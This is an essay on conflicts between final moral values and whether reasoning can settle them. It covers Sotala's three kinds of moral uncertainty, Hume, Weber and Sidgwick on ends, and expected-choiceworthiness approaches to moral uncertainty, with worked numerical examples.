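# Conflicts between final moral values, and whether reasoning can settle them

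## What a conflict of final values is

A conflict of final values arises when two things a person values for their own sake favour different options. Suppose an official learns that a close friend has been stealing from a public fund. Keeping quiet would be loyal, while reporting the theft would serve everyone who depends on the fund. If the official values both loyalty and the common good for their own sake, either choice sacrifices something that matters to the official. Some philosophers attribute such conflicts to ignorance of a moral fact, while others take them as a sign that no right answer exists, so they also disagree about how far reasoning can resolve them.

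In 2012 Kaj Sotala, a writer then working on the prevention of human extinction, called this kind of conflict "intrinsic moral uncertainty" and held that no appeal to instrumental considerations can resolve it.

### Final and instrumental value

*A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) defines a thing as having final value if it is worth valuing as an end, whatever else it may lead to. A thing has instrumental value if it helps to bring about something else of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) illustrates the difference with a chain of questions that starts with why it is good to help people in need. The answer is that it is good that their needs be satisfied, perhaps because this brings them pleasure. We can then ask why their pleasure is good. At some point the only answer left is that something just is good,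 and that thing has final value. Everything earlier in the chain derives its goodness from it. People may stop at different points in the chain, and one thing can have both kinds of value. A friendship, for example, can matter in itself and also be useful.

Many writers call final value "intrinsic value", and *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, gives "terminal value" as another name for it. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, objects to treating "final" and "intrinsic" as equivalent. The contrast between ends and means concerns why people value a thing, whereas the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness concerns where its goodness comes from. For example, the loyal official may care about this friend for the friend's own sake, but only because of the years they have shared, and a stranger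 with exactly the same character would have no such claim. The friend's value would then be final but depend on a relation. Sotala uses "intrinsic" to mean final, and his argument does not depend on the source of the goodness.

A second, more important ambiguity is between what is valuable, which is the encyclopedia's subject, and what a person values, which is Sotala's. A villain may value cruelty for its own sake without cruelty being good. Whether a conflict in what someone values reflects a conflict in what is truly valuable depends on whether there are moral facts for the person to get right or wrong. The definition of a conflict doesn't settle that.

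A conflict of this kind requires at least two final values. Hedonists recognise only one, since they hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain bad. Most philosophers who have written on the question have recognised more, and the encyclopedia reproduces one of the longest lists, drawn up by William Frankena in 1973. It includes life, knowledge, beauty, freedom, honour and adventure, as well as friendship and the just distribution of goods, which are close to the two values that conflict in the official's case. On a theory with a single final value, loyalty and honest administration are both means, and the official's question is which of them yields more of that value.

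### Sotala's three kinds of moral uncertainty

Kaj Sotala wrote *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* (2012), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, because he was dissatisfied with the literature on moral uncertainty, which asks how people should act when they do not know which moral theory is right. A stock example is a technology that would let more people live on another planet at a slightly lower level of well-being than on Earth. An average utilitarian, who wants well-being per person to be as high as possible, would count this as a loss, but a total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's well-being, would welcome it. Sotala complained that writers on such cases had not made clear what it means to be uncertain about a moral theory. In the comments he added that he had skimmed a thesis on the topic and found no account of what a "degree of belief" in an ethical theory is. He proposed separating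 three kinds of moral uncertainty that people mix together.

Descriptive moral uncertainty is uncertainty about what one's own values are. People have no conscious access to the mental processes that produce their moral intuitions. Someone may feel fairly sure that they judge actions mainly by consequences (consequentialism), but still suspect that part of their thinking follows rules or duties whatever the consequences (deontology). A better description of these processes would remove the uncertainty.

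Epistemic moral uncertainty is uncertainty about whether learning more would change any of one's values, and the remedy is to find out more about the world. Sotala's deliberately silly example is a society that hates it when people eat five-sided fruit and wants to jail anyone who does. If its members found out that the fruit made people happier and did no harm, they would change their minds.

Intrinsic moral uncertainty is uncertainty about which axioms, or basic starting values, to endorse. Sotala gave the examples of a person choosing between loyalty to a friend and the common good, and a person drawn to both positive and negative utilitarianism. He wrote that such a question, in its purest form, resembles a confused one, because it is hard even to imagine a state of the world that would answer it. People still have to answer it in order to choose. He pictured the conflict as a power struggle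 between parts of the mind.

Sotala called the scheme very preliminary and suspected that some cases are hybrids. His main example was the "ontological crisis", in which a person discovers that the things they valued do not exist. *Value uncertainty* (2020), a later post by MichaelA on the same site, describes Cameron, who cares about the well-being of "his future self" and then comes to accept that nobody keeps the same identity over time. The new information undermines Cameron's value, but he cannot work out from it what to care about instead.

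Sotala's label "uncertainty" is questionable for the intrinsic kind, unless it means being unsure what to do. MichaelA treats value conflict as something that only looks like value uncertainty. In his example, Dana values both maximising welfare and absolutely respecting people's rights. She may spend a long time trying to discover which of the two she "really" holds, when in fact she holds both. MichaelA's view seems better, because uncertainty implies not knowing something, and a person could know everything about their own values and still find that they conflict.

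The kinds are hard to tell apart from the inside, though. One commenter on Sotala's post pointed out that how people feel can vary independently of how their values really stand. Someone may report a deep internal conflict that more information would dissolve, while someone else may think they only lack a good description when the conflict is real. An official's agony therefore does not show that the conflict is intrinsic. It might end if the official learned one more fact, such as that the friend is about to repay the money.

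Another commenter questioned the word "intrinsic" and suggested "mere internal conflict" or "not finished computing" instead. In his clearest statement of what he meant, Sotala replied that the conflict comes from an agent's holding "mutually incompatible intrinsic values" and that appeal to instrumental considerations cannot resolve it. He disliked "not finished computing" because it implies that the conflict would end if the mind ran for long enough. He allowed that it might, but said it might also turn out that only cutting away or rewriting part of one's own mind would end it. He took no position on whether any conflict is unresolvable in this stronger sense. But his term by definition covers only conflicts that instrumental considerations cannot resolve, so a critic who thinks they can resolve cases like the official's has to argue that those cases are not intrinsic conflicts.

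### Conflicting values and conflicting theories

Sotala's two examples differ in structure. The official can believe that loyalty and the common good both matter, and both beliefs can be true. Loyalty and the common good conflict only because of the circumstances. If the friend had been honest, the official could have served both. Positive and negative utilitarianism, however, conflict in every circumstance, because they are rival accounts of what makes any outcome good.

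Positive utilitarianism, also called classical utilitarianism, counts happiness and suffering equally. If H is the total happiness in an outcome and S the total suffering, measured on a common scale, the best outcome is the one with the highest H − S. According to the EA Forum's *Negative utilitarianism*, the standard form of negative utilitarianism holds that an act is right if and only if it leads to less suffering than any alternative, so only S counts. In an empty world, H and S are both 0. A populated world where H is 100 and S is 1 is better than the empty one under the positive theory, because its H − S is 99, but worse under the negative theory. The theories still disagree if the populated world has no suffering, because it is then better than the empty world under the positive theory but only equal to it under the negative theory. In the EA Forum question *Why do you reject negative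 utilitarianism*, the poster accepted this equal ranking when a respondent pointed it out.

Critics have used this result against the negative theory for decades. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) revises the theory to escape what he describes as the traditional rebuttal, that a duty to minimise suffering would require people to end all sentient life. Karl Popper, whose remarks on suffering started the modern debate, disowned the theory when R. N. Smart raised this objection. As Toby Ord recounts in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, Popper conceded that Smart's conclusion would follow if his principle were a criterion of right action, but said he had meant it only as a rule of thumb for public policy.

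Each theory is meant to be complete, so at least one of them is false, if such theories can be true or false at all. A person who wavers between them is much like someone unsure of a fact, who can have a credence, or degree of belief, in each possibility. Sepielli's *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty* examines the proposal that people ought to treat uncertainty about fundamental morality more or less as they treat ordinary factual uncertainty. The proposal does not directly apply to the official, who is certain that both loyalty and the common good matter. MichaelA suggests that someone in Dana's position might use the same methods but replace the credence in each theory with a number for how important each value feels.

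This distinction draws on Bernard Williams's *Ethical consistency* (first published in 1965; online edition 2009), which compares moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. When a person notices that two beliefs cannot both be true, that is a reason to give up at least one. Noticing that two desires cannot both be satisfied gives no such reason, so someone who wants to live by the sea and also near family inland has made no mistake. *Williams on ethics, knowledge and reflection*, a later essay on his thought, concludes that ethical theories aim to eliminate conflict, whereas motivations can conflict and leave a person with reasons for each of two incompatible acts, and no argument removes those reasons.

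Either of Sotala's examples can take the other form. A person may care about both happiness and suffering without believing that either theory is the whole truth. That person has two values and needs an exchange rate between them, a number k such that one unit of suffering cancels k units of happiness, so that the quantity to maximise is H − kS. Tomasik (2013), in *Negative-leaning utilitarianism as classical utilitarianism*, describes his own position this way, saying that negative-leaning utilitarians are classical utilitarians who choose parameter values that take extreme suffering more seriously. No finite k yields the strict negative theory, which gives happiness no weight. Conversely, the official's conflict becomes one between theories if the official begins to suspect that only consequences matter. On that view, loyalty was never a final value, and one side of the conflict rested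 on an error.

### Three senses of settling a conflict

Settling a conflict can mean reaching a decision, a ranking or a reconciliation. The official reaches a decision by reporting the friend or by letting the deadline for a report pass. A ranking is a judgement that one option is better overall. Reconciliation is a change in the person's attitude toward the choice, as when the official, for example, is no longer torn.

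Any of these can occur without the others. An official who tosses a coin and obeys it has decided without ranking the options, and may even be at peace with the result. Another concludes that reporting the theft is better but cannot face doing it, so he has ranked the options without acting on the ranking. A third reports the theft and believes that this was right, but feels like a traitor for years.

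The longest exchange under Sotala's post turned on this. A commenter argued that irreconcilable values cause little trouble in practice, because reality almost never presents a perfect toss-up and one side nearly always wins in the end. For support he pointed to drift-diffusion models, which psychologists and neuroscientists use to describe how brains reach decisions. In such a model a quantity x starts at zero and moves over time until it reaches one of two thresholds, +a or −a, each of which triggers one of the options. Its motion has a steady part, the drift v, which stands for the net pull toward one option, and a random part of strength σ:

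dx = v dt + σ dW

Here dW is random noise. The weaker the drift, the longer the decision takes on average, which fits the experience of agonising over close calls. But even when the drift is zero, x reaches a threshold with probability 1, after an average time of a²/σ². The commenter concluded that such conflicts are unfinished computations, and asked whether Sotala meant something else by resolution, under which a conflict could stay unresolved.

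Sotala replied that, on a brief look, the model seemed to predict only that a person will eventually act. It did not seem to rule out that the person remains conflicted about whether the action was right, which he thought common in moral cases. The mathematics supports this. With zero drift, the model is equally likely to reach either threshold, so it chooses as a coin toss would, and nothing in it corresponds to a judgement that the chosen option was better. The objection based on the model succeeds against the claim that a conflict of values must leave a person paralysed, but Sotala had not made that claim.

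He offered his own life as an illustration. He worked on preventing human extinction, which part of him considered the right thing to do. He also had strong negative utilitarian intuitions that the extinction of life would be good in the long run because it would end suffering. He thought humanity was unlikely to survive whatever he did, so he feared that his work was a waste of time, not that it was actively wrong. He also feared that he might do more good by reducing suffering while life on Earth still existed. The conflict "keeps eating into my motivation", he wrote, and changing jobs would not help because he expected to feel guilty about leaving his current work. He had made a decision and was acting on it daily, but he had not reconciled the two values and, it appears, had no stable ranking of them.

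This is weak evidence. Sotala said that his belief in unresolvable conflicts rested mostly on introspection, that he was still young, and that he would change his view if there were theoretical reasons to expect an eventual resolution. One man's report can establish that a person may act and still remain torn for a long time, but not that the person has to remain torn.

### Revising a value and filling it in

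A person can also escape a conflict because the values themselves change, through either revision or filling in. Revising a value means dropping or altering something one did value, while filling it in means making it more definite where it was vague. Suppose the official had always thought of loyalty as standing by one's friends, and had never considered whether that includes covering up a theft. On reflection, the official concludes that it does not, and that standing by this friend means finding a lawyer and visiting the prison. The official has filled in the value without giving anything up, and the conflict turns out to have rested on an unfinished idea of loyalty. But if the official had believed all along that a friend keeps a friend's secrets, thefts included, and now abandons that belief because keeping it would mean sacrificing too much, the official has revised the value and lost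 something by it.

Sotala's drastic remedy, rewriting part of one's own mind, is plainly revision. He saw a problem with it, since someone who already knew which value to remove would have no conflict left to resolve. His milder remedy, an argument persuasive enough to win over most of oneself, could work in either way. Even the person concerned may find it hard to say which has occurred, because the answer depends on exactly what they valued beforehand, and people can be descriptively uncertain about that.

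## The argument that means–end reasoning cannot settle it

Sotala made his claim about instrumental considerations in a comment under *Three kinds of moral uncertainty* and gave no argument for it. Older writing on practical reason contains the materials for one, which runs as follows:

1. Means–end reasoning starts from ends the agent already has. It takes them as inputs and works out how to serve them.
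2. Its verdicts therefore say only how well an option serves some end.
3. When two final values favour different options, means–end reasoning gives one verdict for each value. One option serves the first value better, and the other option serves the second value better.
4. These two verdicts do not rank the options. A ranking also needs a priority (such as "the common good comes before loyalty") or an exchange rate between the two values.
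5. Neither a priority nor an exchange rate is a fact about means.
6. So means–end reasoning alone cannot rank the options.

The official whose friend has stolen from the fund might conclude that silence will protect the friend and that a report will recover the money. Both conclusions can be true, so checking them more carefully won't remove the conflict.

Step 5 needs the most defence. The official could try to settle the conflict by finding out whether loyalty or honest administration produces more happiness, but that would treat both as means to happiness rather than as final values. If the official values loyalty partly for itself and partly for the happiness it brings, the comparison covers only the happiness.

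Adding a third value doesn't help either. Suppose reporting would also save the official's job. Reporting now serves two values and silence serves one, but this favours reporting only if the job and the common good together matter more than loyalty, which is again a claim about weights.

The conclusion is about ranking, so it leaves open whether the official can reach a decision or a reconciliation in some other way.

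### Aristotle and Hume on ends

The first step has a precedent in Aristotle, who wrote in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that "we deliberate not about ends but about means". A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, or a statesman about whether to produce law and order. They assume the end and look for the easiest and best means to it. Then they look for a way to bring about that means, and so on until they reach something they can do themselves. If they meet an impossibility, such as needing money they cannot get, they give up the search. This procedure has no step for choosing between conflicting ends, so a doctor who is also a statesman could not use it to decide whether to heal a patient who is leading a revolt.

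Earlier in the same book, Aristotle describes such a choice. A tyrant holds a man's parents and children and will kill them unless the man does something base. Aristotle discusses whether the man would act voluntarily, and remarks that it is sometimes difficult to determine what one should choose and what one should give up for it. He gives no method for deciding, because particular cases differ so much.

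Scholars disagree about how far Aristotle's denial goes. The Greek phrase translated as "means" literally covers things "toward" an end, and many interpreters think this includes deciding what counts as the end. Some add that a doctor who does not deliberate about healing today must once have deliberated about becoming a doctor. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, replies that Aristotle meant what he wrote. On this reading, he confined deliberation to practical matters within our power and thought our ends come from nature, not individual choice. But he used other verbs, such as "search for" and "define", for his own inquiries into ends, which suggests to Cammack that he thought people could reason about ends without deliberating about them. Neither reading supports the view that ends lie beyond reason altogether.

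In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, David Hume uses "passion" to include any desire or aversion. He argues that a passion does not represent anything, so it cannot be true or false, and reason judges only truth and falsehood. He allows that people can call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads the person to choose means that will not achieve the end. In both cases, the fault lies in the belief. If I want a fruit because I think it is delicious, I stop wanting it when you convince me that it isn't. Hume concludes that where there is no such mistake, reason can neither justify nor condemn the passion, even if someone prefers the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

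Hume describes a case much like the official's in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his later *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. A man wonders whether to help his brother or his benefactor. Hume contrasts him with someone studying a triangle, who uses known relations between its parts to infer an unknown one. The man has no such inference to make. If a relevant fact is missing, he must find it before he judges. Once he knows everything, "the understanding has no farther room to operate", and he then feels approval or blame.

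Hume claims in this passage that someone can know all the relevant facts and still have to choose, and that feeling then makes the choice. The argument against means–end reasoning depends only on the first claim. The second is more hopeful than Sotala's account, since Hume expects the mind to look over the whole case and feel something definite. He doesn't discuss someone whose feelings still conflict.

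Hume is often associated with the view that practical reason consists only of finding means to ends, but he may not have held it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) reports that many philosophers read him more radically, as a sceptic about all practical reason, because on his account even a bad choice of means is only a false belief. John Broome's counterexample is a hotel guest who wants to survive a fire and knows that the window is the only way out, but sits on the sill singing until the flames arrive. The guest has no false belief but is plainly irrational. The example shows that rationality requires people to act on their ends, which Hume's account leaves out, but it does not help them choose between ends. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) corrects the popular picture in a different way, by arguing that Hume gave reason a major role in determining moral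 principles. Hume's appendix also grants reason a considerable share in moral decisions, because only reason can discover which actions are useful.

### Weber on what science can offer

The German sociologist Max Weber applied a similar view to universities in a 1917 lecture to students in Munich, published as *Science as a Vocation* (Weber, 1919). He argued that scholars cannot use science to argue for a practical stand, except when they discuss the means to an end already fixed, because "value spheres" such as the holy, the beautiful and the good stand in "irreconcilable conflict". "Science" here covers all the academic disciplines, including philosophy. He thought that nobody could scientifically refute the Sermon on the Mount, with its command to turn the other cheek, or the rival ethic that tells people to resist evil so as not to share responsibility for it. In his view, each person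 has to decide which of these is God and which is the devil.

Weber still thought that science had a good deal to offer someone facing such a choice. It provides techniques for controlling things and predicting what people will do, and it trains people in methods of thinking. It can also give them clarity about what a stand commits them to. Applied to the official, this clarity would take several forms:

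- **Means.** Silence may require lying to an auditor. If the official cannot accept the lie, there is now a choice between the end and its unavoidable means. A teacher can point out this choice but should not make it for a student.
- **Side effects.** A report may send the friend to prison and leave the friend's children without support. Anyone who chooses to report has to accept these costs too.
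- **Consistency.** A practical stand follows from some ultimate positions and not from others. An official who would report a stranger for the same theft cannot defend silence by saying that the sum is too small to matter. The silence has to rest on friendship.

Weber observed that a technician also has to choose the lesser evil at times, but usually with the main thing, the end, already settled. The end is not settled in ultimate questions, and Weber located the limit of science there.

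This generous account of means–end reasoning explains how such reasoning can transform a choice without ranking the options. An official who learns about the lie and the prison sentence may find the choice much easier, but only because the official already cares about honesty and the friend's children, and already has some sense of how much.

Weber also went further than the six steps. Knoll (2019), in *Max Weber on Politics, Reason, and the Clash of Values*, reads him as holding that values have no ultimate rational, philosophical or scientific grounding, and traces his picture of clashing values to Nietzsche. In the lecture, Weber supports this view mainly with examples, such as that something can be beautiful without being good. Such examples show that a thing can have one value without having another, but not that every kind of reasoning about values must fail.

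### Two worlds and a weight

Sotala's other example, the conflict between positive and negative utilitarianism, allows an exact version of the argument. Suppose someone must choose between two worlds and knows every fact about both. World A contains 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering, and world B contains 200 of happiness and 20 of suffering.

Under positive utilitarianism A is better, by 900 to 180. Under strict negative utilitarianism, which counts only suffering, B is better, by −20 to −100. Views in between give suffering some weight w, which is the exchange rate written as k in the earlier formula:

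value = happiness − w × suffering

A is then worth 1,000 − 100w, and B is worth 200 − 20w. A's value minus B's is 800 − 80w, so A is better if w is below 10, B is better if w is above 10, and they are equal if w is 10.

| World | Happiness | Suffering | Value at w = 1 | Value at w = 5 | Value at w = 10 | Value at w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | 500 | 0 | −1,000 |
| B | 200 | 20 | 180 | 100 | 0 | −200 |

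Both values at w = 10 are 0 because B is one-fifth the size of A and has the same ratio of happiness to suffering, ten units to one. A larger world of this kind is better if ten units of happiness more than make up for one of suffering. If they don't fully make up for it, a smaller world is better and an empty one is best.

New facts can change the choice. If A turns out to contain 300 units of suffering, the difference becomes 800 − 280w, and the ranking flips when w is about 2.9. Someone whose weight is 5 should then switch from A to B. In general, when one world has more of both happiness and suffering, the flipping point is the difference in happiness divided by the difference in suffering. Facts about the worlds determine that point but not w, so they cannot determine whether w is above or below it.

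Asking people how many hours of happiness they would want in return for an hour of severe pain would not be enough to determine w. Using their answers as w assumes that people's own trade-offs ought to set the weight, and a negative utilitarian can reject that assumption. Defining a unit of suffering as the amount that one unit of happiness makes up for would set w to 1, but the disagreement would then be about how many units of suffering A contains.

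The abstract of *Types of uncertainty* distinguishes this kind of problem from ordinary factual uncertainty. A person unsure what state the world is in can assign probabilities to the possible states. In "ethical uncertainty", the person cannot assign precise utilities to the consequences. Someone who can say only that w lies between 5 and 15 may know everything about A and still be unable to narrow its value beyond a range of −500 to 500. Philosophers who believe in exchange rates disagree about whether there is a correct w to find.

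### Conflicts that means–end reasoning can end

Many apparent conflicts between final values do end once people think about means, sometimes because one of the values turns out not to be final. Hume's man who exercises for his health might seem to value health for itself until someone asks him why, and he answers that sickness is painful. Similarly, the official might find that loyalty matters only because friends who protect each other lead happier lives. The official could then judge both loyalty and the common good by happiness, and ask which option produces more of it. But the official may instead imagine loyalty without any of its good effects and find that it still matters.

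Other conflicts come from a factual error. If the auditor already has the bank records, silence will not protect the friend, so loyalty gives the official no reason to keep quiet.

A third possibility is an option that both values favour. The official might persuade the friend to confess and repay the money before the deadline. In the example of the two worlds, a world C with 1,000 units of happiness and 10 of suffering is better than both A and B for every positive w, so anyone who can bring about C can rank it first without knowing w. C is also better under strict negative utilitarianism, since it contains the least suffering.

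Even where no such option exists, a rough weight may be enough. Someone who is sure that w is less than 3 can choose A over B without knowing whether it is 1 or 2. The argument therefore has most force when the agent has no view on the weight, or a view so vague that it includes weights on both sides of the point where the choice changes. This does not refute the argument as a claim about what means–end reasoning can do alone, but it makes the argument matter less often in practice than Weber's image of warring gods would suggest.

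### Sidgwick's dualism

An option that both values favour removes the need to choose between them, but it does not show which value comes first. The clearest example is a problem that the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick left open at the end of *Methods of Ethics*. He thought it reasonable to promote everyone's happiness, but he also thought it irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. He called this the "dualism of practical reason", which Skelton, in *Sidgwick's Ethics*, defines as the thesis that utilitarianism and rational egoism are "coordinate but conflicting requirements of rationality".

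Sidgwick thought that egoists could consistently refuse to become utilitarians. The usual proof requires egoists to affirm that their own happiness is part of universal good, and they can decline to do so. The only other rational way to persuade them is to show that serving everyone's happiness is the best way to serve their own. Sidgwick noted that most utilitarians had relied on this kind of means–end argument, pointing to the pleasures that follow from obeying their rules and the pains that follow from breaking them.

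For example, suppose that returning a lost wallet lowers the finder's happiness by 5 units and raises the owner's by 20. Universal happiness rises by 15, so utilitarianism favours returning it, while egoism favours the finder keeping it. If the owner pays a reward that raises the finder's happiness by 6 units and lowers the owner's by 6, the finder gains 1 overall and the owner gains 14. The total gain is still 15, and now both principles favour returning the wallet. Their agreement does not show that either is more basic, and they conflict again if the owner withdraws the reward.

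Sidgwick thought that duty and self-interest generally coincide in any tolerable society, but that nobody could prove from experience that they always do. Better laws, better-directed praise and blame, and moral training could bring them closer. A God who rewarded duty and punished its neglect would make them coincide completely. Without such a God, Sidgwick concluded, practical reason would be "divided against itself" whenever the two conflicted, and the stronger group of non-rational impulses would settle the matter.

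G. E. Moore attacked this solution in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). He accused Sidgwick of supposing that two contradictory principles would stop contradicting each other if the facts were different. The principle that my happiness is the only good contradicts the principle that everyone's happiness is the only good, even if the same conduct always serves both.

Moore is right about principles of that form, and his point applies to positive and negative utilitarianism. Both theories would rank world C first if it were available, but they would still be rival accounts of what makes it good. He is less clearly right about Sidgwick. Unlike two claims about the only good, two requirements on conduct are consistent as long as a person can always meet both. Divine rewards would therefore remove Sidgwick's practical problem, but they would not settle which requirement has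 priority where there are no such rewards. *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008) also finds a problem about knowledge in the dualism, because the two principles cannot both be self-evident if they conflict.

### Whether ends are only inputs

Step 1 is true of means–end reasoning by definition, since reasoning that assessed final ends would be reasoning of another kind. But the conclusion that no reasoning at all can rank the options requires a stronger form of step 1, on which ends are only ever inputs to practical reasoning. Opponents reject this stronger form. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) notes that many accounts treat practical reasoning as solely instrumental, while others insist that it is more than that.

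The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* presents the main case for doubting that reasoning can assess ends. Criticism of an end seems to need a standard independent of what people happen to want, and it is hard to see where such a standard would fit in the world that natural science describes. But the principle that people should take the means to their ends is itself such a standard, because it applies to them whether or not they want to follow it. A sceptic who rejects all independent standards has to give up that principle as well.

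Korsgaard raised a related objection in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, arguing that the principle "cannot stand alone". Unless some norms direct us to adopt certain ends, nothing requires us to take the means to the ends we have. If the principle held without such norms, people could give themselves reasons simply by adopting worthless goals. This is a serious objection to the stronger form of step 1, but it does not yet help the official, because norms that ruled out cruelty as an end could still approve of both loyalty and the common good.

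Some philosophers in Hume's tradition propose that practical reason should also coordinate all of a person's ends, without assessing them from outside. Someone might, for example, give up leisure for a career that matters more to them. Decision theory makes this precise with the rule that agents should choose the option with the highest expected utility. The method works when the agent's preferences already include the relative importance of the ends. Without that information, the calculation lacks an input it needs. If the official's preferences do include it, the official was only unsure what those preferences were. Standard decision theory assumes that preferences are complete, and whether rationality requires this is a separate dispute.

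Another attempt uses "means" in a broad sense, in which a part is a means to the whole. Playing one bar of a sonata, for example, is a means to playing the sonata. Loyalty and honesty might be means to a good life in the same way, so the official could ask which option contributes more to a good life. But this question has no answer until the official has some idea of how much loyalty and how much honesty a good life contains, and any such idea already includes the missing priority between the two.

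The more promising replies reject the stronger premise. Some philosophers hold that people can make vague ends such as loyalty more definite by reasoning about what those ends require. Others hold that reasons come from what is valuable, not from what people desire. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, deciding whether something is valuable takes real evaluative thought, so deliberation cannot be only about means.

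Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer apply this kind of reply to Sidgwick's dualism. They argue that evolution explains the appeal of egoism, which counts against treating that appeal as insight into what we have reason to do. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, answers that universal benevolence is open to the same objection. Both sides are asking whether we have reason to pursue an end, a question outside the scope of means–end reasoning. If such questions have answers, the official may not know which of the two values has priority.

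## The view that the conflict is ignorance of a moral fact

If there is a fact about which of two values has priority, someone torn between them may simply not know it. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) begins with cases like this. Alice has £20, which could pay for a restaurant meal or for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows what the money would do but not how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. Similarly, a government might know every effect of a carbon tax and still not know how to weigh the people who would bear its costs now against those who would benefit later.

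On this view, the missing priority between loyalty and the common good is itself a moral fact, so someone who holds the view can accept the whole argument against means–end reasoning. The official is certain that both values count but may not know how much each counts in this case. MacAskill and colleagues allow for this, since their "theories" can be complete systems, such as utilitarianism, or single considerations, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die.

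The view holds that a correct answer exists, and that people who don't know it should act as they would under any other kind of ignorance. Its defenders have argued mostly for the second claim.

### Moral and factual ignorance

Sepielli starts with an asteroid that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of wiping out humanity in 20 years, and a million-dollar device that would deflect it. We should build the device even though it will almost certainly be a waste of money. He asks whether an improbable moral claim can guide us in the same way when a great deal depends on it. For example, there may be only a small chance that killing animals for food is seriously wrong.

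The best argument for treating empirical and moral ignorance alike concerns a person who cannot tell which kind she has. In MacAskill and colleagues' example, Sophie is sure that she must not eat an animal that is a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes a being a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different decisions, she might have reason to work hard at classifying her doubt before ordering lunch, which seems absurd. The example is persuasive if both questions have answers, but it doesn't show that the moral question has one.

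Some philosophers object that it makes no sense to give a basic moral claim a 35% chance of being true, because such a claim is necessarily true or necessarily false. But the claim that the 1,000th digit of π is a 7 is also necessarily true or necessarily false, and someone who hasn't worked out the digit should still have a credence of 0.1 in it and be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is true.

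Sepielli prefers to use "epistemic" probabilities, which people express when they call something likely and which do not depend on how confident anyone is. He rejects using a person's actual confidence because a Nazi's certainty in his moral views would not excuse what he did.

### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

Under factual uncertainty, the standard rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average of its possible values weighted by their probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues apply the same rule to moral theories. They use "choiceworthiness" for the strength of the reasons to choose an option. If P(T₁) is the agent's credence in theory T₁, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory, the expected choiceworthiness of A is:

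EC(A) = P(T₁) × CW₁(A) + P(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + P(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the rule with a lottery winner whose problem resembles the official's. The winner has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, on which giving the money to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and giving it to close relatives is worth 10. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a view that includes special obligations to family, on which giving to the charity is worth 40 and giving to the relatives is worth 60. The expected choiceworthiness of giving to the charity is 0.4 × 1,000 + 0.6 × 40 = 424, and that of giving to the relatives is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 60 = 40. Under the rule, the winner should therefore give to the charity, even though the family view is more likely to be correct.

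Under the main rival, which MacAskill and colleagues call "My Favorite Theory", people should follow whichever theory they find most credible. The lottery winner would then give to the relatives. This rule has the advantage of not requiring anyone to compare a number from one theory with a number from another, but it doesn't account for how much is at stake. Susan, for example, has to decide how to use a drug that could help a human or a chimpanzee, and is evenly divided on whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on both views, while each alternative is permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. Splitting it seems sensible, but Susan would never do so if she always followed one of her theories.

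The rule also depends on how people count theories. Under the rule, someone with a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a rival should follow utilitarianism. If they then learn that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and give each 0.3, the rival becomes their favourite, even if both versions recommend the same act. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the rule, reply that two versions count as one theory only if the agent is certain that the versions will never recommend different acts.

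This reply makes matters worse for someone who is unsure of an exchange rate. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.1 in positive utilitarianism, and spreads the other 0.9 equally over 90 weights for suffering, all between 11 and 20. All 90 weights favour B in the choice between worlds A and B from the previous section. But each has a credence of only 0.01, so the person's favourite theory is positive utilitarianism, and the rule selects A. Choosing the option most likely to be right would select B, but would still ignore the stakes.

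### The two worlds again

Now suppose someone has credence p in positive utilitarianism and 1 − p in strict negative utilitarianism. On the positive theory, A is better than B by 720. On the negative theory, B is better by 80. These figures assume that one unit on each theory represents the same amount of choiceworthiness. To drop that assumption, multiply all the negative theory's values by a positive number k. The difference in expected choiceworthiness is then:

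EC(A) − EC(B) = 720p − 80k(1 − p)

A is the better choice if this is positive, which means k must be less than 9p/(1 − p). At p = 0.5, k must be below 9. If k is 1, A is better as long as p is above 0.1, so even someone who is 85% confident in the negative theory should choose A. If k is 20, B is better unless p is above about 0.69.

The person's credences therefore do not determine the choice without a value for k. Multiplying the negative theory's values by k does not change how that theory ranks worlds or gambles between worlds. It is hard to see what could make one value of k correct.

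### Comparing stakes across theories

In *Does MITE Make Right?*, Hedden argues that the theories provide no way to compare them. His main example is a policy that would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion but halve average happiness. If average happiness is now x, total happiness would rise by 6 billion × x, while average happiness would fall by x/2. If we compare these numbers directly, the rule recommends the policy unless the agent thinks the average view is over 12 billion times as likely as the total view. Multiplying the average view's numbers by a large constant would avoid this result. But with any multiplier, the average view outweighs the total view when the population increase is small enough, and the total view outweighs the average view when it is large enough. Hedden thinks any choice of the crossover point is arbitrary.

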